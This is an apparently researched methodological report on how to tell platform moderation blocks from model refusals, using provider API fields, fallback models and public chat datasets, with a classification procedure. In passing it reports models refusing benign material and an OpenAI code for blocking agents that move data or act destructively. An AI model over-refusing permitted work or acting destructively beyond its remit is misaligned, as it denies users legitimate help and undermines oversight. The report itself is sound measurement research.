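# Separating platform moderation blocks from model refusals in chat logs

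## Where a refusal in a chat log can come from

A chat log records what a user typed to a chatbot and the response. Researchers use these logs to count refusals, meaning requests that went unanswered for safety or policy reasons, and some then draw conclusions about what a model will and will not do. But a web chatbot is a chain of programs, and the language model is only one of them. A filter before the model can stop the message, a filter after it can withhold the reply, and hidden instructions can tell the model to decline. Many datasets and studies record all of these as "refusal".

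Mistaking a platform block for a model refusal can ruin a measurement. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions inside stories, a content filter stopped 585 of 600 requests to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00.

A *model refusal* is a model-generated reply that declines all or part of a request. A *moderation block* occurs when a filter outside the model stops or replaces a message. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), an audit of how Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini handled questions about the 2024 elections, makes nearly the same distinction. It calls moderation by a layer on top of the model "active" and moderation through fine-tuning, the further training that shapes the model itself, "passive". A study that counts blocks and model refusals together measures a *pooled refusal rate*,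 the share of requests not answered for safety or policy reasons. That rate can rise because a provider tightened a filter, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Before the model answers

A filter can block a request before it reaches the model. Skill Struck's *FAQ* for teachers describes such a case. The company's school chat sends messages through OpenAI's moderation before they reach Claude, and OpenAI's system flags text that could lead to violent or graphic content, including horror and monsters. This kind of service is called a *moderation endpoint*. It scores text for policy violations and returns flags rather than answers, and the website decides what to do with them. According to Skill Struck, the same text passes if someone types it directly into Claude. The log of a blocked chat might show the student's message followed by a notice or by nothing, and anyone who knew only that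 the site ran on Claude would blame Claude for the missing answer.

After the website, the request reaches the company that hosts the model. Microsoft says that on its Azure cloud, a filtering system works alongside OpenAI models and runs both the prompt and the completion (the model's reply) through a set of classifiers. An *input block* occurs when a filter stops the user's message before the model answers. The log then contains an error, an empty reply or a *canned message*, which is a fixed, prewritten text that appears in place of a model's answer. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot had a canned message for elections that began "Looks like I can't respond to this topic." Stanusch and colleagues inferred from the web page's code that Microsoft had added a separate blocking layer for such prompts that May.

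Input filters check more than the user's question. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists memory, files, web search results and content from connected services among the things its classifiers check, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. A few paragraphs in a long prompt may be enough. For a guessing game, *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) gave models up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia at once, and two Chinese providers, Z.ai and Moonshot, rejected the largest prompts with a bare error. A search for the cause found three paragraphs, about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual who was an early promoter of human rights, and a Hong Kong activist. Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent, blocking ten identical requests in a row after two earlier requests with the same prompt had passed.

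Sometimes the cause lies outside the message. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks* for developers, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If OpenAI has blocked an individual end user, that user gets an error on every later request to GPT-5, whatever its topic.

When a request clears the input filter, the model receives it along with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the provider, the platform or a developer places before the conversation. If the model writes a refusal because the prompt's author instructed it to decline the topic, the result is a *system-prompt constraint*.

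When a system message tells a model to refuse, the log shows an ordinary reply, often without the instruction. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a taxonomy of refusals, has a category for refusals that stem from system messages, but it could collect only a limited number of them because most public datasets omit system messages. These refusals also don't always sound scripted. *sudoLLM* (2025) instructed models to refuse unsafe requests with one fixed message, and the models still produced many variations on it.

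### The model, the output filter and the fallback

The model may also decline because of its training. The clearest cases come from models that researchers run themselves. For *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two Llama models on university servers to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. No provider's filter screened the text, but the models' guardrails still led to what the researchers call "substantial narrative erasure".

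A model refusal leaves generated text in the log, but that text can be so repetitive that it is easy to mistake for a canned message. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 GPT-4o refusals without a stated reason and found that 72% were identical.

An *output block* is a moderation block applied to text the model has already begun or finished writing. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it automatically blocks responses that its classifiers judge to go against the models' safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in. The same document says that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a partial or general answer where full detail could be unsafe. Such an answer looks similar in a log, but it is a model refusal of part of the request.

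The record an output block leaves in the log depends on when the block happens. If the response was already streaming to the user, the log may keep a fragment of it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, tells them to discard such fragments, so if they follow this advice, their logs will contain less than the user saw. OpenAI sometimes delays the stream while it runs a check. If the output fails the check, no text appears, and the record looks just like that of an input block.

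Answers also break off for reasons unrelated to policy. In the Wikipedia guessing game, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its highest reasoning setting used up its output limit before finishing the visible reply. A researcher needs the *stop reason* to tell this kind of cutoff from one caused by policy. The stop reason, which some providers call the finish reason, is the field in an API response that records why generation ended. An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model.

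After a block, the request may go to a *fallback model*, a second and usually less capable model. Anthropic's own apps do this by default. For example, a request that the cybersecurity classifiers block on Claude Opus 5.5 can go to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered. Developers who use the API have to turn fallback on. Once an API conversation has fallen back, Anthropic may send later turns straight to the second model for about an hour. Those turns have no handover marker because no model declined them, but the response still includes the name of the model that served it.

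OpenAI also moves conversations between models without blocking anything first. Signs of acute distress are one trigger (OpenAI, 2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applies message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). If nobody asked and the log keeps only the text, the log won't show the switch.

The log entry depends on how someone reaches the model (the *access route*), which can be through a web page, an API, a third-party platform or locally run weights (the files that make up the model). *R1dacted* (2025) reports many prompts that a model answered when run locally but that the same model's web chat censored. The entry also depends on the logging software. Anthropic's API marks a classifier's decline with the stop reason "refusal", while Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security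 Institute (AISI), stores the same event as "content_filter", according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks* page. An Anthropic billing guide distinguishes classifier blocks from model refusals but notes that both arrive with the same stop reason.

Researchers may add another layer, a *judge model*, which is a language model that labels other models' responses, for example as refusals. Content filters can block judges too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the provider's filter stopped Claude Opus 4.8 from labeling five examples.

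### What users learn, and flags that stop nothing

OpenAI's *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* gives two possible reasons for a block. The prompt may conflict with the usage policies, for example because it is harmful or illegal or could lead to output that breaks them, or it may look like an attempt to manipulate the system or get around its rules. OpenAI attributes the detection to "the system", which could mean a filter or the model, so users learn little about where the block happened.

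OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools, including an internal version of the company's moderation endpoint, that check prompts, completions and uploads. If they find a problem, OpenAI typically either warns the user or blocks the model from responding. It may also prevent the user from sharing the chat, which would keep that conversation out of any dataset built from shared chats.

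OpenAI has further checks for biology and cybersecurity, which can slow an answer down or keep it from appearing. According to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of such a check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

Chat logs can make a warning look like a block. A *moderation tag* is a label that a moderation classifier attaches to a logged message. It does not show that a filter stopped the message, and many tagged conversations went ahead. Khan Academy's *Why was my conversation with Khanmigo flagged?* explains that the tutoring chatbot uses OpenAI technology to flag profanity and references to violence, among other things. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* acknowledges that the company's moderation sometimes puts a warning on safe text in Playground, where people try out its models.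 A flag may also serve purposes the user never sees. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review flagged conversations and can dismiss them as low risk. OpenAI notes elsewhere that even a warning to the account holder does not in itself suspend the account. A researcher who treats every tag as a refusal will therefore miscount conversations in which the user got a full answer.

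### Unwilling or unable

Some replies fail to answer for reasons unrelated to policy. *Cannot or Should Not?* mainly divides refusals into those where the model cannot do something and those where it should not. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded 166 refusals by GPT-4.1 in its first round of data collection, and in 103 of them the stated reason was the length of the text. Counting those 103 would make GPT-4.1 look more than twice as restrictive as the other 63 warrant.

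*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using matched sets of prompts. It found a shared commitment to decline inside the model, with features specific to each kind emerging sharply only in the final layers. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so someone with a log from a closed model usually has only the stated reason to go on.

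### One request, six records

Suppose a user pastes in a newspaper report of a massacre and asks for a short summary. In its 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI says it aims to allow neutral questions about violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, which would include this request. But GDELT Project's *How LLM Guardrails Often Prove Fatal To Breaking & Major Story News Analysis*, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, describes major commercial models that would not summarise any coverage of events in Gaza. Depending on where the failure occurs, the massacre request could leave any of the following records (the wording is invented).

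| What the log holds | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| An error and no text | A filter stopped the request, or held back the answer before any of it appeared | The provider or the website |
| "This topic is not available. Try a web search." | A filter put a canned message in place of an answer | Whoever set up the filter, again the provider or the website |
| A sentence and a half of summary, then nothing | The model was answering and an output filter cut it off | The provider or the website, against what the model was doing |
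| "I can only help with homework questions." | The model followed its system prompt | The author of the system prompt |
| "I'm not comfortable summarising these killings." | The model declined with no instruction or filter involved | The model, as its developer trained it |
| A complete summary under another model's name | A classifier stopped the request and a fallback model answered | The provider, for the first model; the second model complied |

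Neither the error nor the canned message shows whether the model ever received the report. A study would probably score the fragment as a failure to answer, although it is evidence that the model was willing to answer. The homework reply shows that the model obeys the site's operator, but hardly anything about how it treats reports of massacres. The fallback answer counts as a success for the second model, but the model the user chose may not have produced any text.

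In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tried to infer a refusal's source from the form of the reply. Of 156,486 answers to requests for information about political figures, 3.3% were refusals, which they sorted into three groups: errors, canned refusals (the exact text recurs at least a set number of times) and generated refusals (everything else that a judge model labels a refusal). They assumed that errors and canned refusals come from moderation rules and that generated refusals come from the model's fine-tuning.

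Sorting refusals by whether their wording varies is a sensible first step, but the massacre example shows how it would misclassify some of them. It would count the homework reply as generated if the wording varied, even though the site's operator ordered that reply, and it would count a stock sentence of the kind GPT-4o repeats as canned, even though the model wrote it. The sample text for a generated refusal, which begins "Unfortunately, I do not have access to actual data on people", reads more like a statement of inability than a refusal on principle.

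Asking a chatbot why it refused does not reliably show where the refusal came from. In *Whose Safety?*, Isackson (2026) asked Gemini a question in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris. Gemini refused, answered a similar question in English, and attributed the refusal to its safety filters. That explanation may be correct, but a model can produce it whether or not a filter acted, so the exchange does not establish that one did.

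A researcher therefore needs to know which of these records are evidence about the model's values, meaning what its training disposes it to do and to decline, and how to tell from the log alone which kind of record they have. The table partly answers the first question. The second is harder because few logs record the source of a refusal.

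## What API responses record about a block

The text of a chat rarely shows whether the platform or the model stopped a request, but the API response usually contains more information. It includes an HTTP status, a number that shows whether the request succeeded (200) or failed (400 or higher). It usually also includes a stop reason and a count of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The provider fills in these fields, so they are the most direct evidence of a block that an outsider can get. However, providers use them differently. For example, "refusal" points to a filter in an Anthropic response but to the model in an OpenAI response.

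### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three cases. If a classifier stops the text, the response has the stop reason "refusal". If the input fails a validation or copyright check, the API returns a 400 error. If Claude itself declines, the reply is ordinary text. Its stop reason would normally be "end_turn", the same as for a full answer.

Other Anthropic pages are less clear. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* first explains "refusal" as "Claude declined to respond" and only later adds that safety classifiers return this value. Anthropic's billing guide uses the value for model refusals too. The newer pages deserve more weight, since one of them sets out the three cases side by side. A researcher should therefore read "refusal" as a moderation block, though a few model refusals may be mixed in. The meaning may also change, because Anthropic announced in 2025 that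 future versions would extend the value to all types of refusal, and the current documentation still describes the API as consolidating around it.

A block of this kind arrives with status 200, so a script that counts errors will miss it. In a batch job, where a developer submits many requests at once, the blocked item even has the result type "succeeded". The useful information is in an object called "stop_details", which names one of five policy areas, according to Anthropic:

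- "cyber", for requests that could enable cyber harm
- "bio", for requests that could enable biological harm
- "frontier_llm", for help with developing competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for requests that the model write out its internal reasoning
- "general_harms", for other areas of the usage policy

Two of these can stop harmless requests. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict help with competing models. A "reasoning_extraction" block often comes from a prompt that asks for a scratchpad section or a "reasoning" field before the answer. Researchers often write such prompts, so an experiment's answer format could trigger blocks regardless of what the experiment asks about.

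The output token count shows whether the block happened before or after the model started writing. If the classifier acted before any output, the content is empty and the count is zero. If the model had started writing, the count is above zero, even in some cases where the text is gone. For example, when a non-streaming request falls back to a second model partway through, the API drops the first model's partial text but still reports its token count.

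Billing is a weaker clue. When a block comes before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in the categories "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction", where it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for "cyber", "general_harms" or blocks without a category. This suggests that a "cyber" block is weaker evidence of a harmful request than a "bio" block. But in June 2026 Anthropic didn't yet charge for any block that came before output, so you can't infer the category from a missing charge in an older log.

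Anthropic also has an older error, "Output blocked by content filtering policy", that is easy to misread. According to Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, it generally comes from efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, not from a judgment that the content is improper. In *How to turn this off?*, a user of the code editor Cursor posted this error, which appeared under the title "Bad request", and the forum reply attributed it to Claude's content safety filters. Studies of a model's values should exclude these cases, because a copyright filter blocking a song lyric or a software licence has little to do with what the model finds objectionable.

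### From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the 2026 models

The filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, were much narrower than the current ones. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A coding task could also trigger them if it contained text that only looked like an attempt to hide something. Anthropic warned developers about encoded strings, long hexadecimal sequences, commit hashes and complicated system prompts.

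Anthropic advised developers whose requests hit the filter to switch to Sonnet 4, which had different safety measures, or to have their code retry there automatically. If Sonnet 4 answers a prompt that Sonnet 4.5's filter stopped, the two models may still be equally likely to answer it when no filter intervenes.

By late 2026 the classifiers covered several Fable and Opus models as well as Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and the policy areas extended well beyond weapons. A 2025 response gave a stop reason but no explanation. The June 2026 format had four categories, and "general_harms" came later, so a null category in a June log may cover requests that would have a named category today. Anthropic can also now run the retry on its own servers. It recommends a fallback model based on the category, except for "reasoning_extraction", where it recommends none and tells developers to change the prompt.

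### OpenAI

In OpenAI's Responses API, a message from the model consists of parts. According to OpenAI's *Get a model response*, a part has the type "output_text" if it is ordinary text and "refusal" if it is a refusal from the model. A "refusal" part is about the best evidence there is of a model refusal. Its absence is weaker evidence that the model didn't refuse, since a model can also decline in ordinary text.

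Other fields record filtering. The reason listed for an incomplete response may be "content_filter", or "max_output_tokens" if the reply reached its token limit. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API also has a "content_filter" finish reason, which OpenAI says means that content was left out because of a flag from its filters. Other blocks return errors with codes such as "invalid_prompt" and "bio_policy".

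The code "misalignment_policy_violation" needs separate treatment. The details that come with it can classify the event as potentially unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity. These labels fit an AI agent's actions better than a user's request. A study that counted such a block as a refusal would record that the model declined to act, when the platform may have blocked it for acting too readily.

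The code "invalid_prompt" has covered at least two policies. In September 2025, Powell (2025) posted a notice about violations on Azure in *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*. The error text for a biosecurity violation was "Invalid prompt: we've limited access to this content for safety reasons". For an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, it began "Invalid prompt: your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy". Both errors had the same code, so only the text distinguishes a question about pathogens from a prompt that says "think step by step", one of the phrases a forum moderator told Powell to remove.

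The raw GPT-5 response in *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* shows that OpenAI's own API also returned the usage-policy text. Users report getting it for harmless material. One developer, in *GPT-5.1 "Invalid Prompt" errors for innocent Icelandic texts*, roughly estimated the failure rate at 5 to 10 percent. Researchers comparing languages would want to check for such errors before concluding that GPT-5.1 is more cautious in Icelandic.

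The `invalid_prompt` code can also appear when no policy is involved. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records a service fault on July 29 that took about an hour and a half to resolve. A study run during that time that counted refusals by the code alone could have shown a sudden, false rise.

Cybersecurity blocks have their own code, "cyber_policy", whose meaning depends on the customer's contract. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI can suspend access for a user or a whole organisation when suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold, and later requests return this code. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the company also blocks individual requests, sometimes mid-stream. Without knowing the contract, a researcher can't tell from a single "cyber_policy" error whether the current prompt caused it.

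### Microsoft Azure

Most of the information below about Azure's filters comes from developers' posts on Microsoft's forums. These posts are good evidence of what an error looks like, but not of how often or why it occurs.

Azure returns an input block as an error with status 400. *Azure OpenAI Model Upgrades* (ShwetaI, 2025) quotes the error message, which gives the cause as "the prompt triggering Azure OpenAI's content management policy". The errors began when ShwetaI, a Microsoft employee, moved an application from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini and kept the old prompts. Comparing refusal rates before and after the move would have made the newer model look stricter, although the filter had produced the errors. *Azure OpenAI API* (dw-eastwind, 2026) reports the codes "content_filter" and "ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation" for a routine search in a catalogue of industrial safety equipment.

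When Azure filters the output instead, the status can look normal. In pamims's *Should Content property ever come back null with FinishReason=ChatFilter with no exception*, a developer got a reply with no content, the finish reason "ContentFilter" and a charge for output tokens. According to a reply in the discussion, the model had probably produced a result that Azure's filter then removed. The token count is the only trace of that result, and a log without it would make it look as if the model had produced nothing.

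The hardest response to classify on Azure is "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request," which reads like a model refusal but may not be one. Yoshioka (2025) received it with content filters turned off, and the response status was "incomplete", which would be odd for a reply the model had finished. Xinyu He (2026), a Microsoft employee, got the same sentence from a GPT-5.4 deployment in reply to "hi", with no change to the code or the system prompt.

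Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters set to Lowest*, got this reply to requests about booking medical appointments. Respondents disagreed about the cause. One blamed a built-in safety layer that customers can't configure, and another found GPT-5.4 more restrictive than its predecessors. Moving the deployment to a different Azure region solved the problem, which is evidence against the model's values as the explanation, but nobody established the cause. A study that uses Azure should classify the source of this reply as unknown.

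Azure can also shut out a customer altogether. Nell (2025) received a "Forbidden" error saying that Microsoft had temporarily blocked the resource (the customer's Azure deployment) because of earlier behaviour.

### Google Gemini and DeepSeek

Google's Gemini API has traditionally distinguished blocked prompts from blocked outputs. If a filter stops the prompt, the response has a "blockReason" and no answer. If it stops the output, the finish reason is a value such as "SAFETY" or "PROHIBITED_CONTENT". The API can also attach moderation tags called safety ratings, which give the probability of harm in several categories.

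Some Gemini errors don't clearly identify why a request was blocked. In *Unable to Access Gemini Omni Flash Preview Using Gemini API Key*, Kumar described an error that cited sensitive words in the prompt but had the code "invalid_request", which could have many causes. Kumar thought the account was the problem. Blocking can also depend on the access route. In *Gemini Image API PROHIBITED CONTENT While working in chat*, a developer reported that the API blocked many image requests, but the same prompt worked every time in Google's chat app.

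DeepSeek's API is known for the error "Content Exists Risk". The wording clearly indicates a filter, but not whether the risky content came from the user or the model. AI Watchman, the system used in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, recorded some of these providers' error strings.

| Provider | Input block | Output block | Model refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", no output tokens; status 400 if the input fails validation | Stop reason "refusal" with output tokens, or the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy" | Ordinary text, normally with "end_turn" |
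| OpenAI | Error whose text blames the prompt, often with the code "invalid_prompt" | Incomplete response with the reason "content_filter", or a policy error in mid-stream | A part of type "refusal", or ordinary text |
| Azure | Status 400, "content_filter" or "ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation" | Finish reason "ContentFilter", no content, output tokens counted | Ordinary text, but one stock sentence has a disputed source |
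| Gemini | A "blockReason" and no answer, or an error | Finish reason such as "SAFETY" | Ordinary text with "STOP" |
| DeepSeek | Error "Content Exists Risk", though the wording leaves the side open | Finish reason "content_filter" | Ordinary text with "stop" |

### How a retry puts the wrong name on an answer

Fallback models help customers but complicate research. Suppose a program sends Claude Fable 5 a question, a classifier blocks it, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The "model" field in Anthropic's response names Opus 4.8. But many programs save the name of the model they requested, which is already in their settings. The log then wrongly attributes the answer to Fable 5 and has no record of the block.

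Streaming makes it harder to tell which model wrote a reply. If the classifier acts after Fable 5 has written two sentences, Opus 4.8 continues from there, and the user sees one continuous reply. The first event in the stream names Fable 5, so a program that takes the model name from that event will credit Fable 5 with the whole text. The correct attribution comes later, in a marker between the two models' text and in a list of attempts called "usage.iterations".

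That list is the best place to look. It has a "message" entry for each model that declined and a "fallback_message" entry for the model that took over. In later turns that go straight to the second model, the requested model never runs and has no entry, so those turns provide no evidence about it.

Traffic on Anthropic's servers can also affect the result. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API skips it and returns the original block, so whether a prompt counts as answered or refused could depend on when it was sent.

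A retry may also leave no trace in the response. If a developer followed the 2025 advice and wrote their own retry from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4, each call returns a separate response, and an application that logs only the final one has no record of the block. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, re-sends a request once if the output filter stops it before Claude has finished thinking or started any text or tool call. It shows the error only if the second attempt also fails. If the filter blocked half of such attempts at random, Claude Code would show an error about a quarter of the time.

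*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that silently moved some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised within days and made the switch visible, with a reason given in the API response. Logs from those first days may contain answers from the less capable model under Fable 5's name, and no field would identify them.

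### Where the record fails

Some policy codes are hard to look up. OpenAI's guide to error codes covers wrong keys, spending limits and overloaded servers, but not "invalid_prompt", "bio_policy" or "cyber_policy". It describes a bad request as one that is malformed or lacks a required parameter, so a developer who relied on it would look for a coding mistake instead of a policy block. The documented lists also change. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* listed two reasons for an incomplete response in May 2026, and the current reference lists four.

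A normal stop reason doesn't guarantee that the model ended the turn itself. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a product for long-running tasks, a turn that a classifier stopped can still end with "end_turn", and the details object can be null. An empty reply is also not always a block. Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and a stop reason of "end_turn", typically after using a tool, because it treats its turn as finished.

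More information disappears in the software between the provider and the log. These layers give every provider's response a common format, and the common format often has fewer values than the originals:

- UK AISI's Inspect keeps the category when a block stands, and its label "content_filter" is arguably more accurate than Anthropic's "refusal". But if a researcher turns on its option to fail on such events, the error message begins "Model refusal", which is wrong for a classifier block. By default the tool sends the blocked attempt on to scoring, typically for a zero.
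- OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, turns several internal errors into "invalid_prompt" in its version of the Responses API. One of them means that the prompt was too long.
- Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, raises an error for a "content_filter" response only if it is empty. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* explains that any partial or refusal text otherwise becomes ordinary output. Half a sentence that a filter cut off then enters the log as a finished answer.

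The Strands Agents framework, by contrast, has separate values for content that a safety mechanism filtered, for a guardrail policy that stopped generation, and for a streaming classifier that intervened. But researchers who inherit a log usually can't choose the software that made it, and if that software recorded two causes under the same value, they can't separate them by analyzing that field.

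### A decision procedure

The procedure below sorts a raw response into four groups. It relies more on error text than on error codes, because the code "invalid_prompt" can mean a policy block, a service fault or an overlong prompt.

```
sort(r):    # r = one raw response, saved before other software changes it

    # A fallback can hide a block, so record declined attempts first
    for each attempt in r that a later model took over:
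        if attempt.output_tokens > 0:  record OUTPUT BLOCK for attempt.model
        else:                          record INPUT BLOCK for attempt.model
    credit the result below to the model that served r

    started = (r.text is not empty) or (r.output_tokens > 0)

    if r came through Azure and r.text is the stock sentence
       "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request.":
        return UNKNOWN              # model or filter

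    if r contains an error:
        if the error concerns a user, account or resource:
            return UNKNOWN          # may have nothing to do with this prompt
        if the error text blames the output:
            return OUTPUT BLOCK
        if the error text or code cites a content policy or risk:
            if started:                          return OUTPUT BLOCK
            if the error text blames the prompt: return INPUT BLOCK
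            return UNKNOWN          # probably a block, but the side is unclear
        return UNKNOWN              # fault, bad format, overlong prompt

    if r gives a reason for blocking the prompt:
        return INPUT BLOCK

    if the stop reason, incomplete reason or stop details
       report a refusal or a content filter:
        if started:                              return OUTPUT BLOCK
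        if r is from Anthropic and r.output_tokens = 0:
            return INPUT BLOCK
        return UNKNOWN              # a block, but the side is unclear

    if r.text is not empty:
        return MODEL TEXT
    return UNKNOWN                  # empty reply or missing fields
```

In OpenAI responses, a message part of type "refusal" is the model's own text, so it belongs under MODEL TEXT, and the phrase "report a refusal" must not match it. MODEL TEXT also contains full answers, ordinary model refusals and system-prompt constraints, so researchers need to sort it before counting refusals. If a reply contains text from two models, they should split it at the fallback marker.

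The procedure labels "Content Exists Risk" as UNKNOWN unless text had already appeared, but it should still be counted as a moderation block. The comments in the procedure are therefore worth saving with the result.

For this to work, a log must keep:

- the date and time, the provider and the access route
- the model requested and the model named in the response
- the HTTP status and the complete error, including its text
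- the stop reason in the provider's original wording, any reason for an incomplete response, and any reason for blocking the prompt
- the details of the block, including a category that is null
- all text, including fragments, with the type of each part and any fallback markers
- the token counts for every attempt
- each retry as a separate record, even if a later attempt succeeded

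## What public conversation datasets keep and lose

Most researchers who study how people use chatbots download a public dataset and never see a raw API response. They often use LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat or one of the releases from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. These datasets include the text of each conversation and the name of the model, but have no listed field for HTTP status, stop reason or system prompt. The decision procedure above would therefore label almost every reply MODEL TEXT, even when a filter had written the reply or changed the question.

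### Three collections

LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley and other universities, ran a free website where anyone could chat with language models without registering. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from the site, dating from April to August 2023. Users could talk to one model, choose two to compare, or get answers from two anonymous models side by side. The dataset covers 25 models, but almost half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B.

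LMSYS ran the open models itself, so no model provider's filter screened conversations with Vicuna or Llama. It accessed GPT-4 and Claude through their companies' APIs, where a provider's filter could block a request before it reached the model. A difference in refusal rates between Llama and GPT-4 in this dataset could therefore be partly due to how LMSYS accessed the models.

Each record has a conversation ID, the model's name, the text, a language tag and the output of OpenAI's moderation endpoint. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, also lists a turn count and a redaction flag. The release has no timestamps, user identifiers or sampling settings (which control how much chance affects a model's choice of words). Without timestamps, a researcher can't check whether refusals rose on the day a provider changed its filter or had a fault.

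Chatbot Arena shows a user two models' answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. LMSYS (2023) announced a release of 33,000 of these comparisons in July 2023. According to the dataset card for *chatbot_arena_conversations*, they come from about 13,000 IP addresses and date from April to June 2023. Each comparison includes a timestamp, an anonymised user ID, the user's vote and two labels for harmful content.

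WildChat comes from a chatbot on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting the researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) count 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 in the version they used. Kireyev used a larger version, WildChat-4.8M. It records the time, a scrambled form of the user's IP address, the exact model version and the sampling settings, so it is the best of the three for detecting a change over time.

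| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Arena comparisons (33,000) | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April to June 2023 | From April 2023; the first million end in May 2024 |
| Models | 25, open and closed | 20, open and closed | OpenAI models only |
| Possible filters | The website's; the provider's for closed models | The same | OpenAI's; possibly the website's |
| Date of each conversation | No | Yes | Yes |
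| User identifier | No | Yes | Yes, a scrambled IP address |
| Sampling settings | No | Not listed | Yes |
| Status, stop reason, system prompt | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

### The 54,427 flagged conversations

Zheng and colleagues ran every message in LMSYS-Chat-1M through OpenAI's moderation endpoint. They counted a conversation as flagged if the endpoint flagged any message in it, from either the user or the model. By that rule, 54,427 conversations (5.4%) are flagged, including 33,968 with a flag for sexual content.

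These tags mark flagged messages, not blocked ones. Zheng and colleagues deliberately left unsafe conversations intact, and many include replies that the moderation endpoint also flagged. Across the seven models they break down, 22,570 conversations contain a flagged reply, and the endpoint could flag those replies only because no filter had stopped them. For Vicuna-33B, 7,083 conversations have a flagged user message and 6,721 have a flagged reply, so a researcher who counted its tags as refusals would mostly be counting harmful answers.

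The numbers for Llama-2-13B-chat are very different, with 831 flagged requests but only 53 flagged replies. Model refusals probably explain most of that gap. Kireyev found that this model refused 68% of the prompts with a moderation score above a low threshold, and no provider's filter was involved. But the tags alone can't establish that the model refused, because refusals and harmless answers both normally go unflagged.

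OpenAI's API still separates tagging from blocking. OpenAI says that even when a developer asks for moderation scores in the same request as an answer, "the model still generates normally".

A missing tag is also weak evidence that a request was harmless. Zheng and colleagues built a test from 110 messages that an older version of the endpoint had not flagged, most of them toxic. The newer version scored 0.36 out of 1, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. Because the test uses only messages that the older version missed, it doesn't measure the miss rate for the whole dataset, but it does show that some untagged requests are harmful. Another classifier would also have flagged a different number of messages. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) improved a baseline classifier's detection of toxic requests by training it on examples from real chats.

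### What the Arena's software did with flagged messages

The software behind the Arena, FastChat, is open source. A copy of its single-model chat page on Hugging Face confirms that the program could replace a user's message with a fixed notice and send the notice to the model. It works like this:

1. The user submits a message, and a function called `moderation_filter` checks it.
2. If the function flags the message, the program writes the original to a technical log on the server. It then replaces the message with a constant called `MODERATION_MSG`. The comment in the code is "overwrite the original text".
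3. The program adds the notice to the conversation as the user's turn.
4. It sends the conversation to the model, and the model answers the notice.
5. It saves the conversation, with no field for the replacement.

Suppose someone asks Claude for a violent scene and the filter flags the request. Claude receives a moderation notice instead and might write, "I apologise for the confusion. Is there something else I can help with?" (an invented example). A refusal classifier could easily count this reply as a refusal, but Claude never saw the request. In this report's terms it is an input block, even though the model wrote the reply in the log.

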